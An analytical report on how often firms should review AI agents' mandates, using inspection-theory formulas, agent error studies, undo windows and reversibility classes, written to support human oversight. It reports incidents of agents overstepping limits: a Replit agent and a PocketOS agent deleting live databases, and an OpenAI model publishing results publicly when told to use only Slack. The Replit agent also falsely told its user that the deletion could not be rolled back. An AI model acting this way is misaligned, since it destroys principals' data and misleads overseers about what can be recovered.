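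Yan and colleagues' first dataset covers 163 sessions of coding agents working on five software projects and contains 161 errors, which are either invalid actions or false statements about the project. In one session, an agent tried to open a script at the wrong location and three minutes later reported that a setup step was missing, although the code it had inspected contained that step. They fitted one model with incident history and one without, then compared their forecasts on 78 later sessions containing 52 incidents. The model with history predicted the timing of incidents better, a gain equivalent to a likelihood about 21% higher per incident (90% interval 6% to 40%).

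The second dataset covers 950 benchmark runs by 12 models. A failure is an error such as a command with a required part missing. About one run in six (159) had a failure, and one in three of those (53) had at least one more. The second rate is higher partly because some models and tasks are more error-prone than others, but incident history still improved predictions after Yan and colleagues accounted for the model and the task scenario.

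The evidence is weaker than it looks from these totals. Only eight of the 78 test sessions had more than one incident. Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. They chose the larger test set after trying a smaller one, on which the improvement in timing was not clearly different from zero. The history model did slightly worse in one of the five projects.

The timescale is a bigger problem for renewal. In the coding sessions, the longest-lasting effect the model allowed for fades to under 1% of its initial size within 15 minutes. That is a reason to recheck an agent soon after an error, but it is weak evidence on whether an error in March makes another more likely in April.

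For longer intervals, a better argument is that an incident is evidence about whether the mandate is mistaken. Suppose a mistaken mandate has a 30% chance of producing a visible incident in a given month and a sound one has a 5% chance. With these invented figures, an incident multiplies the odds of a mistake by six. If a mandate had passed two reviews and had a 6% chance of being mistaken, an incident would raise that to 27%. This is above the 20% it began with, so returning to the first interval is about right.

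How long the interval should stay short depends on what caused the incident. If the agent misread a pack size and ordered 500 taps instead of 50, the wrong number may still be in its notes and could cause an error in the next order. Once somebody corrects the notes, the risk is mostly gone. But if the supplier's catalogue is confusing, errors will continue for as long as the firm buys from it. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that difficult tasks can make incidents cluster even when no incident causes another, and their data can't fully separate the two explanations.

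The same paper also simulates a supervisor who can take control from an agent and hand it back. In runs that started with the agent in charge, raising the contagion between incidents from 0.5 to 1.5 times its standard strength increased the share of time under human control from 0.9% to 74%. After quiet spells, the simulated supervisor checked less and handed control back sooner. The simulation assumes that human checking weakens the chain of incidents, so it shows how a sensible supervisor would behave if that were true, but it isn't evidence that checking works.

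### When the person judging the risk is wrong

The most serious weakness of risk-based intervals is that managers who think the lowest-price rule is harmless will put the mandate in a low-risk tier. This was also an argument for a fixed calendar. On the earlier figures, a principal who puts the chance that a mandate is mistaken at 5% when it is really 20% is in about the same position as one who has counted two clean reviews that never took place.

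One remedy is to define tiers by facts that someone else can check, such as a spending limit or the power to sign contracts. Even if the managers were wrong about the lowest-price rule, they would still have to put the agent in the upper tier because it can drop suppliers. The Common Rule partly does this, using a published list of research that qualifies for faster approval. But lists go out of date. HHS has promised to reconsider this one at least every eight years, yet when it last reviewed its guidance, in January 2019, boards were still sorting research by a list from 1998. Similarly, a firm that wrote its tiers before agents could negotiate contracts may not have listed that power.

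Starting every mandate on a short interval also helps, because the first review then comes early even if the managers are overconfident. But it can't help with a fault the reviewer can't see. The same problem arose in Cadence, where Wang and colleagues examined 284 failed runs and attributed 27% of them to misdiagnosis by the monitor. When a misdiagnosis leads to a favourable verdict, the scheduler lengthens the interval when it should shorten it. So the evidence for lengthening the interval should include something besides the reviewer's opinion, such as delivery times or complaints from the warehouse.

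### Long clean records and rare disasters

A good record is also weak evidence about rare failures. If an agent has completed *n* orders without a serious failure, and orders are independent, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level. The purchasing agent places 2,080 orders in a year, so a year without a serious failure is compatible with a failure rate of one in 700, or about three serious failures in the next year. The firm could tolerate that if a serious failure means 500 unwanted taps, but it would need far more evidence than one clean year if a serious failure means an order large enough to bankrupt it.

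An agent's record should change its renewal interval only within limits that depend on the worst plausible loss. A clean year may justify extending the purchasing agent's interval from two weeks to 13, but not to 26. An agent that could ruin the firm with a single order needs a lower spending limit, because no renewal schedule can reliably ensure a review before that order. In the Cadence experiments, 23 of the 284 failed runs had finished before the first inspection. All 23 involved an agent that packs several actions into one step, and Wang and colleagues suggest counting actions as well as steps.

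A record is evidence only about the conditions that produced it. If the developer replaces the agent's underlying model, or the firm adds the power to sign contracts, the clean reviews were of a different arrangement and the interval should go back to its starting length. The same applies if somebody is exploiting the schedule. A dishonest supplier who knows that good behaviour lengthens the agent's intervals can deliver faultlessly until week 30 and start overcharging once the next renewal is 12 weeks away. An occasional renewal at a random date makes that plan riskier.

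### Low tiers that nobody watches

When mandatory annual review ended for much low-risk research, institutions lost a way to keep track of minimal-risk studies and collect information such as yearly conflict-of-interest disclosures, according to an expert interviewed by the trade journalist Melinda Young. Institutions then needed another way to learn which studies were still running. A firm that moves its stationery agent to a long renewal interval could likewise forget that the agent exists.

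A lighter check can fill the gap. Under the policy in Brown University's *Revised Common Rule*, the university monitors the released studies, partly to confirm whether each is still running. But knowing that a study is still running doesn't show whether the researchers are following the rules. In an interview with Stacey Kusterbeck, Tsan recommended yearly audits and complained that "most people don't conduct audits and assume that everything is fine".

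The bathroom firm's equivalent of Brown's check is a short message every quarter asking a named person whether the stationery agent is still needed. This takes a minute and catches abandoned mandates, but it wouldn't catch bad instructions. To catch those, the firm could pick two of its 24 low-tier mandates at random each month and review them as thoroughly as the risky ones, which adds 24 decisions a year to the original 120. The random reviews also test the tiers. If they find serious faults as often as the monthly upper-tier reviews do, the firm has drawn the line between the tiers in the wrong place.

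## The case for scaling the interval to how fast consequences build up

A firm with risk tiers knows which mandates to renew more often, but it still has to pick the intervals. The bathroom firm guessed when it chose monthly renewals for its upper tier, and it could have defended weekly ones just as easily. A firm can choose better by comparing the cost of a renewal with the loss from waiting for one, which depends on how quickly harm builds up once something goes wrong.

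Engineers face the same problem with equipment that can fail unnoticed. If a hospital's standby generator breaks, staff may not find out until the next test or power cut. Testing it daily wastes labour, but testing it yearly could leave the hospital without backup for months. Inspection theory, the branch of reliability engineering that deals with such cases, has a short formula for the interval between tests.

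### The square-root rule

Let *c* be the cost of one renewal, λ the average number of faults that arise per day, and *h* the harm that a fault does each day until somebody catches it. If the interval is τ days, renewals cost *c*/τ a day. A fault is equally likely to arise at any point in the interval, so it runs for τ/2 days on average before the next renewal and does *h*τ/2 of harm. With λ faults a day, the total is

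daily cost = c/τ + λhτ/2.

The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. The cost is lowest where the derivative, −c/τ² + λh/2, equals zero, which gives

τ = √(2c/(λh)).

Suppose a renewal takes a manager's afternoon and costs the firm $300. A fault arises once every 100 days on average (λ = 0.01) and costs $600 a day, about a fifth of what the purchasing agent spends. The best interval is then √(600/6) = 10 days. These inputs are invented, but they show how the costs behave:

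| Interval | Renewals, per day | Harm, per day | Total, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | $60 | $15 | $75 |
| 10 days | $30 | $30 | $60 |
| 20 days | $15 | $60 | $75 |
| 28 days | $11 | $84 | $95 |
| 91 days | $3 | $273 | $276 |

An interval half or twice as long as the best one costs only 25% more than the minimum, so the firm doesn't need precise inputs. But on these figures, renewing every quarter costs more than four times the minimum.

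At the best interval, the cost of renewals equals the cost of faults that run between them, as *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) points out for a similar problem in computing. The firm can therefore correct its interval without estimating λ and *h* separately. Suppose it spent $10,000 on renewals last year and lost $40,000 to faults. The best interval is the current one multiplied by the square root of 10,000/40,000, so the firm should halve its current interval.

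### Where the rule comes from

In *Inspection policies*, Kaio and Osaki (1988) describe the best-known inspection model, which they credit to Barlow and colleagues. In that model, only an inspection can reveal a failure, and every inspection is instant, perfect and harmless to the equipment. The owner pays a fixed cost for each inspection and for each unit of time that a failure goes undetected.

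Nakagawa's textbook chapter *Inspection Policies* derives the square-root formula from this model for failures that arise at a constant rate. The formula approximates an exact condition, e^(λτ) − 1 − λτ = λc/h, which would give the bathroom firm an interval of 9.8 days instead of 10. Nakagawa also notes that the standard formula for how often to reorder stock has the same form.

A similar problem arises in computing, where a program that runs for days can save its state at intervals so that a crash destroys only the work done since the last save. In *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974), John W. Young put the best interval at the square root of twice the product of the time a save takes and the average time between failures. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues give a simpler derivation in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*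 (2024), and show that allowing for recovery time barely changes the answer if saving is much quicker than recovery and recovery is much quicker than the average gap between failures.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures the interval for AI agents in steps instead of time. The agent checks its work every *k* steps and redoes the whole batch if it finds an error. If each step has a small probability ε of error, and a check takes as much work as *c* steps, the best *k* is roughly √(c/ε). The factor of 2 disappears because the agent loses the full batch, whereas a fault in a mandate runs for only half the interval on average.

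They tested a more exact form of this rule on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using 16-step chains of arithmetic in which the model got about 5% of steps wrong. When a check took as much work as 1, 4 or 16 steps, the interval that needed the least total work, of those they compared, was 4, 8 or 16 steps, as they had predicted. The best interval therefore doubled each time the work per check quadrupled. The checker was a program that made no mistakes, so the test supports the calculation behind the rule but is little guide to how well it would work with human reviewers, who miss errors.

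Zhao and colleagues add that waiting has no advantage if the cost of a check grows in proportion to the number of steps it covers. A manager who reads every order spends as long on ten days' orders whether she reads them in one sitting or in ten. Only the fixed part of the cost, such as arranging the meeting and collecting the figures, is a reason to wait. If $100 of the $300 is fixed and the rest is reading time, the best interval falls from 10 days to 5.8.

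### Ten times the speed, the same number of orders

Now suppose the firm opens more warehouses and its agent works ten times faster, placing 400 orders a week instead of 40. If each order is as likely as before to introduce a fault, and each order placed under a fault does as much harm, λ rises to 0.1 a day and *h* to $6,000. The best interval falls to √(600/600) = 1 day. The agent places about 57 orders in that day, as many as it placed in ten days at the old speed.

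The number stays the same because speed cancels out of the formula. Let *v* be the number of orders per day, *q* the chance that an order introduces a fault, and *g* the harm per order while a fault lasts. Then λ = qv and h = gv, and the number of orders in the best interval is

vτ = √(2c/(qg)).

A mandate that comes up for renewal every 57 orders therefore needs no adjustment when the agent speeds up, whereas a 10-day interval becomes ten times too long. Keeping the 10-day interval at the new speed would cost the firm $3,030 a day in renewals and harm, compared with $600 a day if it renewed the mandate daily.

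Counting money works the same way, and is better if a fault wastes a share of the agent's spending. The equivalent limit is about $29,000 of orders.

Activity is a worse measure for faults that come from outside, such as a supplier changing hands, because they occur at the same rate however many orders the agent places. If all faults were of this kind, a tenfold increase in speed would raise *h* but leave λ at 0.01, and the best interval would be 3.2 days, or about 180 orders. In a slow season with a tenth of the usual orders, it would be 32 days, or 18 orders. Renewing every 57 orders would mean renewal after one day in the first case and after 100 days in the second, and either would cost the firm about 74% more than the minimum. An outer limit of about a month would prevent the 100-day wait.

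### Harm that compounds, and faults that were there from the start

The rule assumes that a fault does the same harm every day. Some faults get worse. Suppose the agent estimates demand partly from its own past orders. One order for too many taps raises the estimate, so the next order is larger still. If the daily harm starts at *h* and grows at a rate *r*, the best interval is the solution of

c = (λh/r²)[1 + e^(rτ)(rτ − 1)].

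With the firm's figures, if harm doubles every week, the best interval falls only from 10 days to 7.7, but renewing every four weeks would cost $278 a day, compared with $95 when harm stays level. A firm that suspects the harm from its faults compounds should therefore err towards short intervals. A fault that does all its damage at once and can't be reversed gives no reason to shorten the interval, because any later renewal comes too late.

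A mistake in the original instruction runs for the whole of the first interval instead of half of it. If the mandate has a 20% chance of being mistaken and a mistake costs $600 a day, each day before the first renewal costs $120 on average. Waiting until day 10 therefore costs $1,200, four times the price of the renewal. Renewing on day 3 instead would save $840. Renewing on day zero wouldn't work, because the managers would have no results by which to judge their instruction. Even on day 3 they would probably miss the flaw in the lowest-price rule, since the nearby supplier wouldn't have left yet.

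For failure rates that change over time, Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* makes the number of checks per day proportional to the square root of the current failure rate. If a new mandate develops faults at four times the later rate, the firm should renew it twice as often at first, every 5 days instead of every 10.

The exact dates matter little. For equipment that becomes more likely to fail with age, Kaio and Osaki compared the best possible schedule with three simpler approximations, and the expected costs differed by less than half a percent.

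### An experiment on when users should check

The closest evidence from human reviewers comes from *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026), a study of when an agent should pause during a task so that the user can check its work. Renewing a mandate is a different decision, but it involves a similar trade-off, because frequent checks take time and rare ones let errors spread.

Zhou and colleagues first observed eight people supervising existing agents on five tasks, which included booking travel, turning invoices into a spreadsheet and playing a cooking game. Most followed the same sequence. They checked whether the result looked right and, if it didn't, went back through the steps to diagnose the first error. Then they told the agent how to correct it and waited while the agent redid the rest. All 40 trials began with a check of the result, 35 went on to diagnosis and 33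 to correction. Seven of the eight people disliked checking only at the end. One said that doing the job without the agent would be easier than having to check every step.

The researchers turned this sequence into a dynamic programme, a method that solves a long problem by starting with its last part and working backwards. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i* and the agent will next pause after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task is

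T(i, j) = confirmation time + P(i, j) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnosis of steps i+1 to m + correction + redoing steps m to j + V(m − 1)].

Here P(i, j) is the chance that steps *i*+1 to *j* are all correct, and the sum covers each step *m* where the first error could occur. V(j) is the expected time to finish from a verified step *j* if the remaining checks are in the best places. The last step always gets a check, and the program works back from there to find the best next check from every earlier step.

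This method lets each step have its own error rate and checking time, unlike the square-root rule. In one simulated 16-step task, most steps were 90% or 95% reliable but four in the middle were only 75% reliable, and the program placed more checks around those four.

Then 48 people from a university community each supervised a simulated agent at shopping, image editing and the cooking game. They did each task once with the scheduled checks and once with a single check at the end. The two versions had different content but an error in the same place. The scheduled checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people (81%) preferred them. They saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but took 4.5% longer when it came late.

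People spent more time on confirmation in total but less on diagnosis and redoing work. Each confirmation was 38% shorter because there was less to look through. This fits the point about reading time, since how long a check takes depends partly on how much has happened since the last one.

The study simulated the agent so that its speed, accuracy and mistakes stayed fixed and only the timing of checks varied. This kept the comparison clean, but the tasks had only 8 to 16 steps and took about four minutes. The study also measured users' time, not harm. Participants who found a wrong item in the shopping cart lost only the time needed to replace it, and no mistake had a consequence comparable to losing a supplier.

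The saving in ordinary use is probably smaller than 13.54%, because every trial in the comparison contained an error. At the accuracy rates Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of runs would have no errors, and the extra checks would only add time to those runs.

More reliable agents also need fewer checks. In a 16-step simulation, the schedule had a check after nearly every step when the agent got 70% of steps right, but only the final check when it got 99% right. Current models may often be close to 99% on short tasks. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 maths problems in which each answer depended on the one before, and it got the final answer right in 65 of 70 chains without intermediate checks. One check at the end may therefore be enough for a short job, but a year-long mandate involves thousands of steps, so even a low error rate can produce several faults before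 the end.

### How often faults arise

Participants expected simple tasks like filling a shopping cart to need few checks, but agents often got them wrong. If intuition is a poor guide to λ, the firm needs data to estimate it.

One possible source is research on how success falls as tasks get longer. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, ran them on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long each task takes a human. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) suggests that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. Its success rate would then have a half-life, so an agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks and 80% on 15-minute tasks. Based on the 59-minute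 figure, a constant failure rate predicts 80% success on 19-minute tasks, which is close given the noise in the data.

Ord's hypothesis would fit the square-root rule, because both assume that λ is constant. He also uses an activity clock, measured in hours of human work, so an agent that gets through ten times as many of those hours in a day has ten times the daily failure rate, as in the purchasing example.

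But Ord abandoned the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had let the failure rate vary during a task, and the rate appeared to fall for every model. If so, an agent that has worked well for a long time is less likely to fail in the next hour than it was in the first, and a principal could lengthen the interval as the work goes on.

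The apparent fall may come from mixing easy and hard tasks, a possibility Ord raised in 2025. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate within every task, but at a higher rate on hard tasks. Among the longest tasks, nearly all the successes will be on easy ones, so the average curve flattens as if the failure rate had dropped. In November 2026, Ruiqi Zhao proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like METR's can't rule out a constant or even a rising failure rate within tasks.

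Ruiqi Zhao then used repeated runs of the same tasks to separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant within a task, the chance that two runs both succeed should equal the chance that one run succeeds at a task twice as long. For the median frontier model, the two chances were equal when the longer task was only about 1.3 or 1.4 times as long, depending on the data release, which suggests that the failure rate rises during a task. No model showed clear evidence of a falling rate.

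But the evidence for a rise is mixed. The rise was fairly consistent for five frontier models in the older data release, but in the newer release it disappeared when Zhao used only tasks whose human times were measured rather than estimated. The method also assumes that tasks of different lengths have the same mix of difficulty. If long tasks are harder per minute, the same pattern could appear without any change during a task.

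Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, measured how accuracy changed within individual runs, using nine older models on synthetic tasks. On long runs, the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. The last third probably includes steps taken after an earlier error, when the agent was already working from wrong information, so the drop doesn't show that new faults become more frequent.

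A constant rate is therefore still a reasonable default, but the firm should estimate λ from its own renewals rather than from METR's tasks. Those tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, so they contain no mistaken instructions and no suppliers that change hands. If reviewers found five faults in 500 days, the estimate is 0.01 a day, with a 95% range of roughly 0.003 to 0.023. The best interval then lies between 6.5 and 17.5 days. Because of the square root, a sevenfold range for λ becomes less than a threefold range for the interval. Across that range, renewing every 10 days costs at most 16% more than the minimum. The true rate may be higher, though, because the records leave out any faults that reviewers missed.

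Keller also gives a schedule for unknown failure probabilities that minimizes the worst-case cost. A firm with no records can use it until the first few renewals provide some evidence.

### Harm that nobody sees or prices

The main objection to the rule is that it needs a figure for harm, and the worst harms may be hidden or have no price.

Hidden harm is partly an argument in the rule's favour. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* considers a system that fails at one time and shows symptoms only later, so that an inspection can find the failure first. Suppose a fault in the purchasing mandate becomes obvious to everyone after *S* days, perhaps because a shelf is empty. For intervals longer than *S*, the daily cost is

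λhS + (c − λhS²/2)/τ.

With the firm's figures, the bracket is positive if *S* is less than 10 days, so the cost keeps falling as the interval grows. Such faults come to light soon enough without a renewal. If faults stay hidden for more than 10 days, the best interval is still 10 days. Renewals are worth their cost because they catch harm that would otherwise stay hidden, so λ should include only faults of that kind.

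Some harms go unseen even when somebody looks for them. In Zhou and colleagues' first study, an agent chose a hotel that was slightly more expensive but had better transport links, and participants struggled to say whether this was an error. More frequent checks wouldn't have helped, because participants needed to decide how much the transport links were worth.

The objection about prices is harder to answer. The lowest-price rule reduced the firm's bills, so a manager who calculated *h* from the accounts would record a saving even though the firm had lost overnight delivery. With *h* at zero or below, the formula gives no reason to renew. It can also miss harm to other people. If late deliveries delay a customer's building work, the formula includes that harm only if the firm chooses to count it.

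A rough estimate of the harm is much better than none. If the true harm is four times the estimate, the interval will be twice as long as it should be, and the cost will be 25% above the minimum. But an average can obscure a small chance of ruin, so the firm also needs its spending cap.

Managers who can't estimate the daily cost of an undetected fault (h) can choose a renewal interval (τ) and calculate the cost at which it would be the best choice, using h = 2c/(λτ²). If a renewal costs $300 (c) and one fault occurs every 100 days (λ = 0.01), renewing every 91 days is best only if an undetected fault costs about $7 a day. Renewing every 28 days is best only if it costs about $77 a day. A warehouse supervisor may not know what overnight delivery is worth, but could probably say whether losing it costs the firm more than $7 a day.

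## The case for keeping the interval inside the undo window

For the first few weeks after the purchasing agent stops ordering from the nearby supplier, the firm can get overnight delivery back with a phone call. Once the supplier has closed the account, a call may no longer work. A figure for harm per day doesn't reflect this change, because it is the same whether the firm finds the fault the day before the account closes or the day after. The *undo window* is the time after an action during which somebody can still reverse its effects with acceptable effort and expense. A fourth way to set the interval is to make it short enough that a renewal, and everything that has to follow it, fits inside that window.

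### An order placed an hour after a renewal

The rule is

interval + time to detect + time to decide + time to reverse ≤ undo window.

The argument for keeping the renewal interval inside the undo window is based on the worst case. If the agent places a bad order an hour after a renewal, nobody reconsiders the mandate until the next one, so the order may wait for almost the whole interval. The average wait is only half as long, but an order that waits longer than average can still miss its return date. The undo window also has to leave time for the fault to become visible, for the manager to decide what to do, and for somebody to do it.

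Suppose the bathroom firm's suppliers accept returns for 30 days after an order. Goods take 12 days to arrive and be counted at the warehouse, so nobody notices a wrong order until then. The manager needs 2 days to decide, and the warehouse needs 4 to pack the goods and return them to the supplier. The longest safe renewal interval is 30 − 12 − 2 − 4 = 12 days.

Suppose that on that schedule the firm renews the mandate on day 0, and an hour later the agent orders 500 taps instead of 50. The next renewal, on day 12, comes an hour before the warehouse counts the taps, so the manager sees nothing wrong. She finds the mistake at the renewal on day 24 and decides by day 26, and the taps get back to the supplier on day 30, just in time. With 13 days between renewals, a mistaken order placed just after day 1 would show up just after the renewal on day 13. The manager would find it on day 26, and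 the taps would get back to the supplier on day 32, about a day late. In practice a warehouse supervisor would probably ring the manager about 500 taps, but the rule has to work for faults that nobody reports.

The firm can look up or measure all of these times, and it doesn't need to know how often faults arise or what they cost. But the times give only an upper limit on the interval. The 10-day interval from the square-root rule is within that limit. If suppliers accepted returns for only 23 days, the limit would fall to 5 days. On the earlier figures, renewals and harm together would then cost $75 a day instead of $60, so the firm would be paying $15 a day to keep the right to return what it bought.

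### Why engineers inspect at half the warning time

Maintenance engineers reason in a similar way about machines that give warning before they fail. A worn bearing, for example, may run hot for weeks before it seizes. Reliabilityweb, a trade site for the field, defines point P (potential failure) as the moment an inspector could first detect the problem, and point F (functional failure) as the moment the part can no longer do its job. The time between them is the P-F interval. Engineers who wait longer than this between inspections can miss the warning.

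For the 500 taps, P is day 12, when the warehouse counts them, and F is day 30, when the right to return them ends, so the P-F interval is 18 days. An inspection on the last of those days would find the mistake too late to fix it. For this reason, the RCM Handbook, a guide to planning maintenance, recommends an inspection interval that leaves enough time for corrective action. Subtracting the 6 days for deciding and returning leaves 12 days again.

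The conventional advice is stricter. In an article for Reliabilityweb, the maintenance engineer Gary West writes that inspecting every half P-F interval is usually enough, which would mean every 9 days for the firm. If a defect appears just after one inspection, the next one leaves half the interval for repairs. But if the inspector misses it then, the following inspection comes just as the part fails. ReliaMag's *P-F Curve Fundamentals* mentions inspecting critical equipment every quarter of the interval.

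West also gives a formula for choosing the fraction, from an earlier edition of Naval Air Systems Command's *The Naval Aviation Reliability-Centered Maintenance Process* (2016). If one inspection has a chance θ of finding a defect, *n* independent inspections all miss it with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting that equal to the largest acceptable probability, *P*, gives

n = ln(P) / ln(1 − θ).

West's example is a structure with 12 hidden bolts, which may collapse on its operator if four of them come apart. The engineers expect two years between the first loosening and a collapse, an inspector spots a loose bolt 90% of the time, and the owner accepts a risk of 1 in 100,000. The formula gives five inspections over the two-year P-F interval, or one every 0.4 years. West treats the 1 in 100,000 as a yearly risk of collapse. Strictly, it is the chance of missing a loosening that has already begun,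 so the yearly risk is lower unless bolts work loose every year.

The same formula shows that the 12-day limit is too long, because the limit assumes the manager finds every visible fault. If her catch probability is 80%, she misses one bad order in five with a single renewal in those 12 days. To reduce that to 1 in 100, the firm needs three renewals, or one every 4 days. At a catch probability of 50% it needs seven, or one every 41 hours, and at 20% it needs 21. West finds it hard to imagine anyone scheduling an inspection with less than a 75% chance of finding the defect. A firm whose reviews are worse than that would do better to improve them than to renew 21 times in 12 days.

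### Forty-eight hours, or none

Undo windows for digital actions are often much shorter than a return period. DBOS, a company that hosts applications, lets customers restore a database to any moment within a retention period. According to DBOS's *Database Application Disaster Recovery Made Easy*, that period is 24 hours for free users, and customers can pay to extend it.

Railway, a cloud hosting company, used to give customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a storage volume if they had made it from the website's dashboard. Deletions made through its API, the interface for software, had no such window, as Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. In April 2026 a coding agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, deleted the company's live database through the API. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running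 Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the backups were on the same volume and were deleted too. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway later recovered the data, and its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions through the API would also wait 48 hours.

A firm that planned its renewals around the "48 hours" shown in the dashboard would have used the wrong number. An agent may take a route that people rarely use, so the firm should measure the window for every route the mandate allows and plan around the shortest window.

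Even a real 48-hour window is awkward for renewals. If a loss is visible at once, and the manager needs 4 hours to decide and 2 to restore the data, the longest workable interval is 42 hours, including weekends. If the purchasing agent deletes supplier files at six on a Friday evening, the window closes at six on Sunday evening, before anyone is back at work. The loss of a live database gets noticed within minutes, with or without a renewal. Old contracts are a bigger worry because nobody may look for them until there is a dispute. Detecting their loss then takes longer than the whole window, so no interval works, and the firm has to buy longer retention or remove the agent's power to delete.

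### When the real window closes first

A formal window, such as a supplier's return policy or a hosting company's retention period, is the time during which someone will accept a request to reverse an action. The action's effects may become permanent before the window closes.

OpenAI had a case of this with a model designed to work on its own for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recounts that the company told the model to post some results, including a better way to train a small language model, only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model published them on GitHub, in the public repository of the NanoGPT speedrun, a benchmark in which contestants try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several contestants had already read it. Six successive record entries, which cut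 the number of steps from 3,030 to 2,890, cite it. One of the six came from another AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, during an evaluation by Prime Intellect.

OpenAI can close a GitHub submission months later, so the formal undo window was practically unlimited. In practice, the window ended when the first contestant read the method. Even a quick withdrawal came too late, so no plausible renewal interval would have helped.

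*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for fully restoring an earlier state. Somebody must have recorded that state in full, the principal must be able to put it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. Publication fails the third condition immediately, so the paper classifies deliberately sending content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message.

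A window can also close early because colleagues keep working. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit text files and then tried to undo the edits. In all eight cases where somebody had since changed the file, restoring the saved copy erased that person's work. A more careful method, which compares the versions and removes only the agent's edit, succeeded in the four cases where the two edits were in different paragraphs. In the four where they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a human to sort out. Waghmare and Sufi built these cases to test particular weaknesses, so the results don't show how often such conflicts happen, but they illustrate why an undo does more damage the longer it is delayed. If the bathroom firm restores Monday's order database on Thursday, it loses three days of its staff's orders along with the agent's mistake.

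### An agent's word on what can be undone

An agent may not be a reliable source on how long the undo window is. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. Despite repeated instructions to change nothing, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported. It then told him that Replit couldn't roll back databases and that it had destroyed every version.

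The agent's claim was false. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and "the rollback did work", he wrote in a post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, listed database changes among the things a rollback would restore. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to the documentation on backups, and its claim nearly prevented the recovery. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have let the undo window close while he rebuilt the records by hand.

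The agent was too pessimistic here about the undo window. An agent that is too optimistic would be worse, because its principal would choose an interval to suit a window that doesn't exist. People also misjudge whether an action can be undone. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that PocketOS at first understood from Railway that nobody could recover its data. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface.

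Even careful reviewers disagree about what is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi drafted a register of 536 tools that agents use and classified each by how well its effects could be reversed. When Sufi later rated 148 of them with an AI's help, only 75 ratings matched the register, and 67 of the rest were stricter. This suggests that a "reversible" label is worth testing, though it doesn't measure accuracy, because Sufi co-wrote the paper and mostly approved the AI's suggestions in batches. The two also tried a documented undo command in Git, a program that tracks versions of files, and found that it lost some information if Git was partway through combining two versions. The bathroom firm could do a similar test by placing a small order, returning it, and timing the refund.

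### Actions that no interval can cover

No renewal interval satisfies the rule if an action can't be undone, or if the undo window is shorter than the time the firm needs to detect a problem, decide what to do and reverse the action. An agent can sign a three-year contract a minute after a renewal, and the firm will already be bound by it at the next one. To protect itself, the firm needs a human decision before the action takes effect, which it can get through action approval, a holding period or staging.

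Waghmare and Sufi's classes are one way to decide which actions need approval. The last column applies them to the purchasing agent:

| Class | Can the effect be reversed? | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | There is no outside effect | Act freely | Comparing quotes |
| R1 | Yes, exactly | Act, then notify | Editing a private reorder list, with a saved copy |
| R2 | Nearly, at a known and limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | Placing an order that the firm can return for a fee |
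| R3 | Only with outside help or open-ended effort | Ask each time | Dropping a supplier |
| R4 | No | Never act alone | Sending one supplier's confidential quote to another |

R2 needs care, because compensating for an action doesn't erase it. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of sending a cancellation after a mistaken notification, and the recipients will still have read the first message. Its proposed rollback screen marks the effects that software can't compensate for, so that users don't think everything can be reversed. *Parallax* (2026) separates changes inside the system from effects outside it. The software saves a copy before an agent overwrites a file or changes a database. Emails and calls to other companies' services may be impossible to undo, so irreversible ones should need a human's approval.

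Requiring approval for every action from R2 upwards produces many requests. Waghmare and Sufi applied their policy to recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted 1,904 approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs. A cruder rule requiring approval for everything except reading would have produced 1,895, so sorting actions by reversibility did not reduce the number of requests. Their policy did stop the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action, compared with 18 under the cruder rule. All of the difference came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, since the page request itself can carry private data out.

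A holding period is a delay between the agent's decision and its effect, during which anyone with authority can cancel. Railway's 48-hour delay is an example, and Abdelwahab summarizes the principle as "make the destructive thing slow". The delay creates an undo window, so the firm can use the rule in reverse to set its length. With renewals every 12 days, 2 days to decide, and a cancellation that takes effect at once, contracts would have to wait 14 days. Some suppliers will withdraw a discount sooner than that, and for those offers the firm needs action approval instead. A contract in a holding period also goes through if nobody looks at it, whereas the agent can't sign if nobody answers a request for approval.

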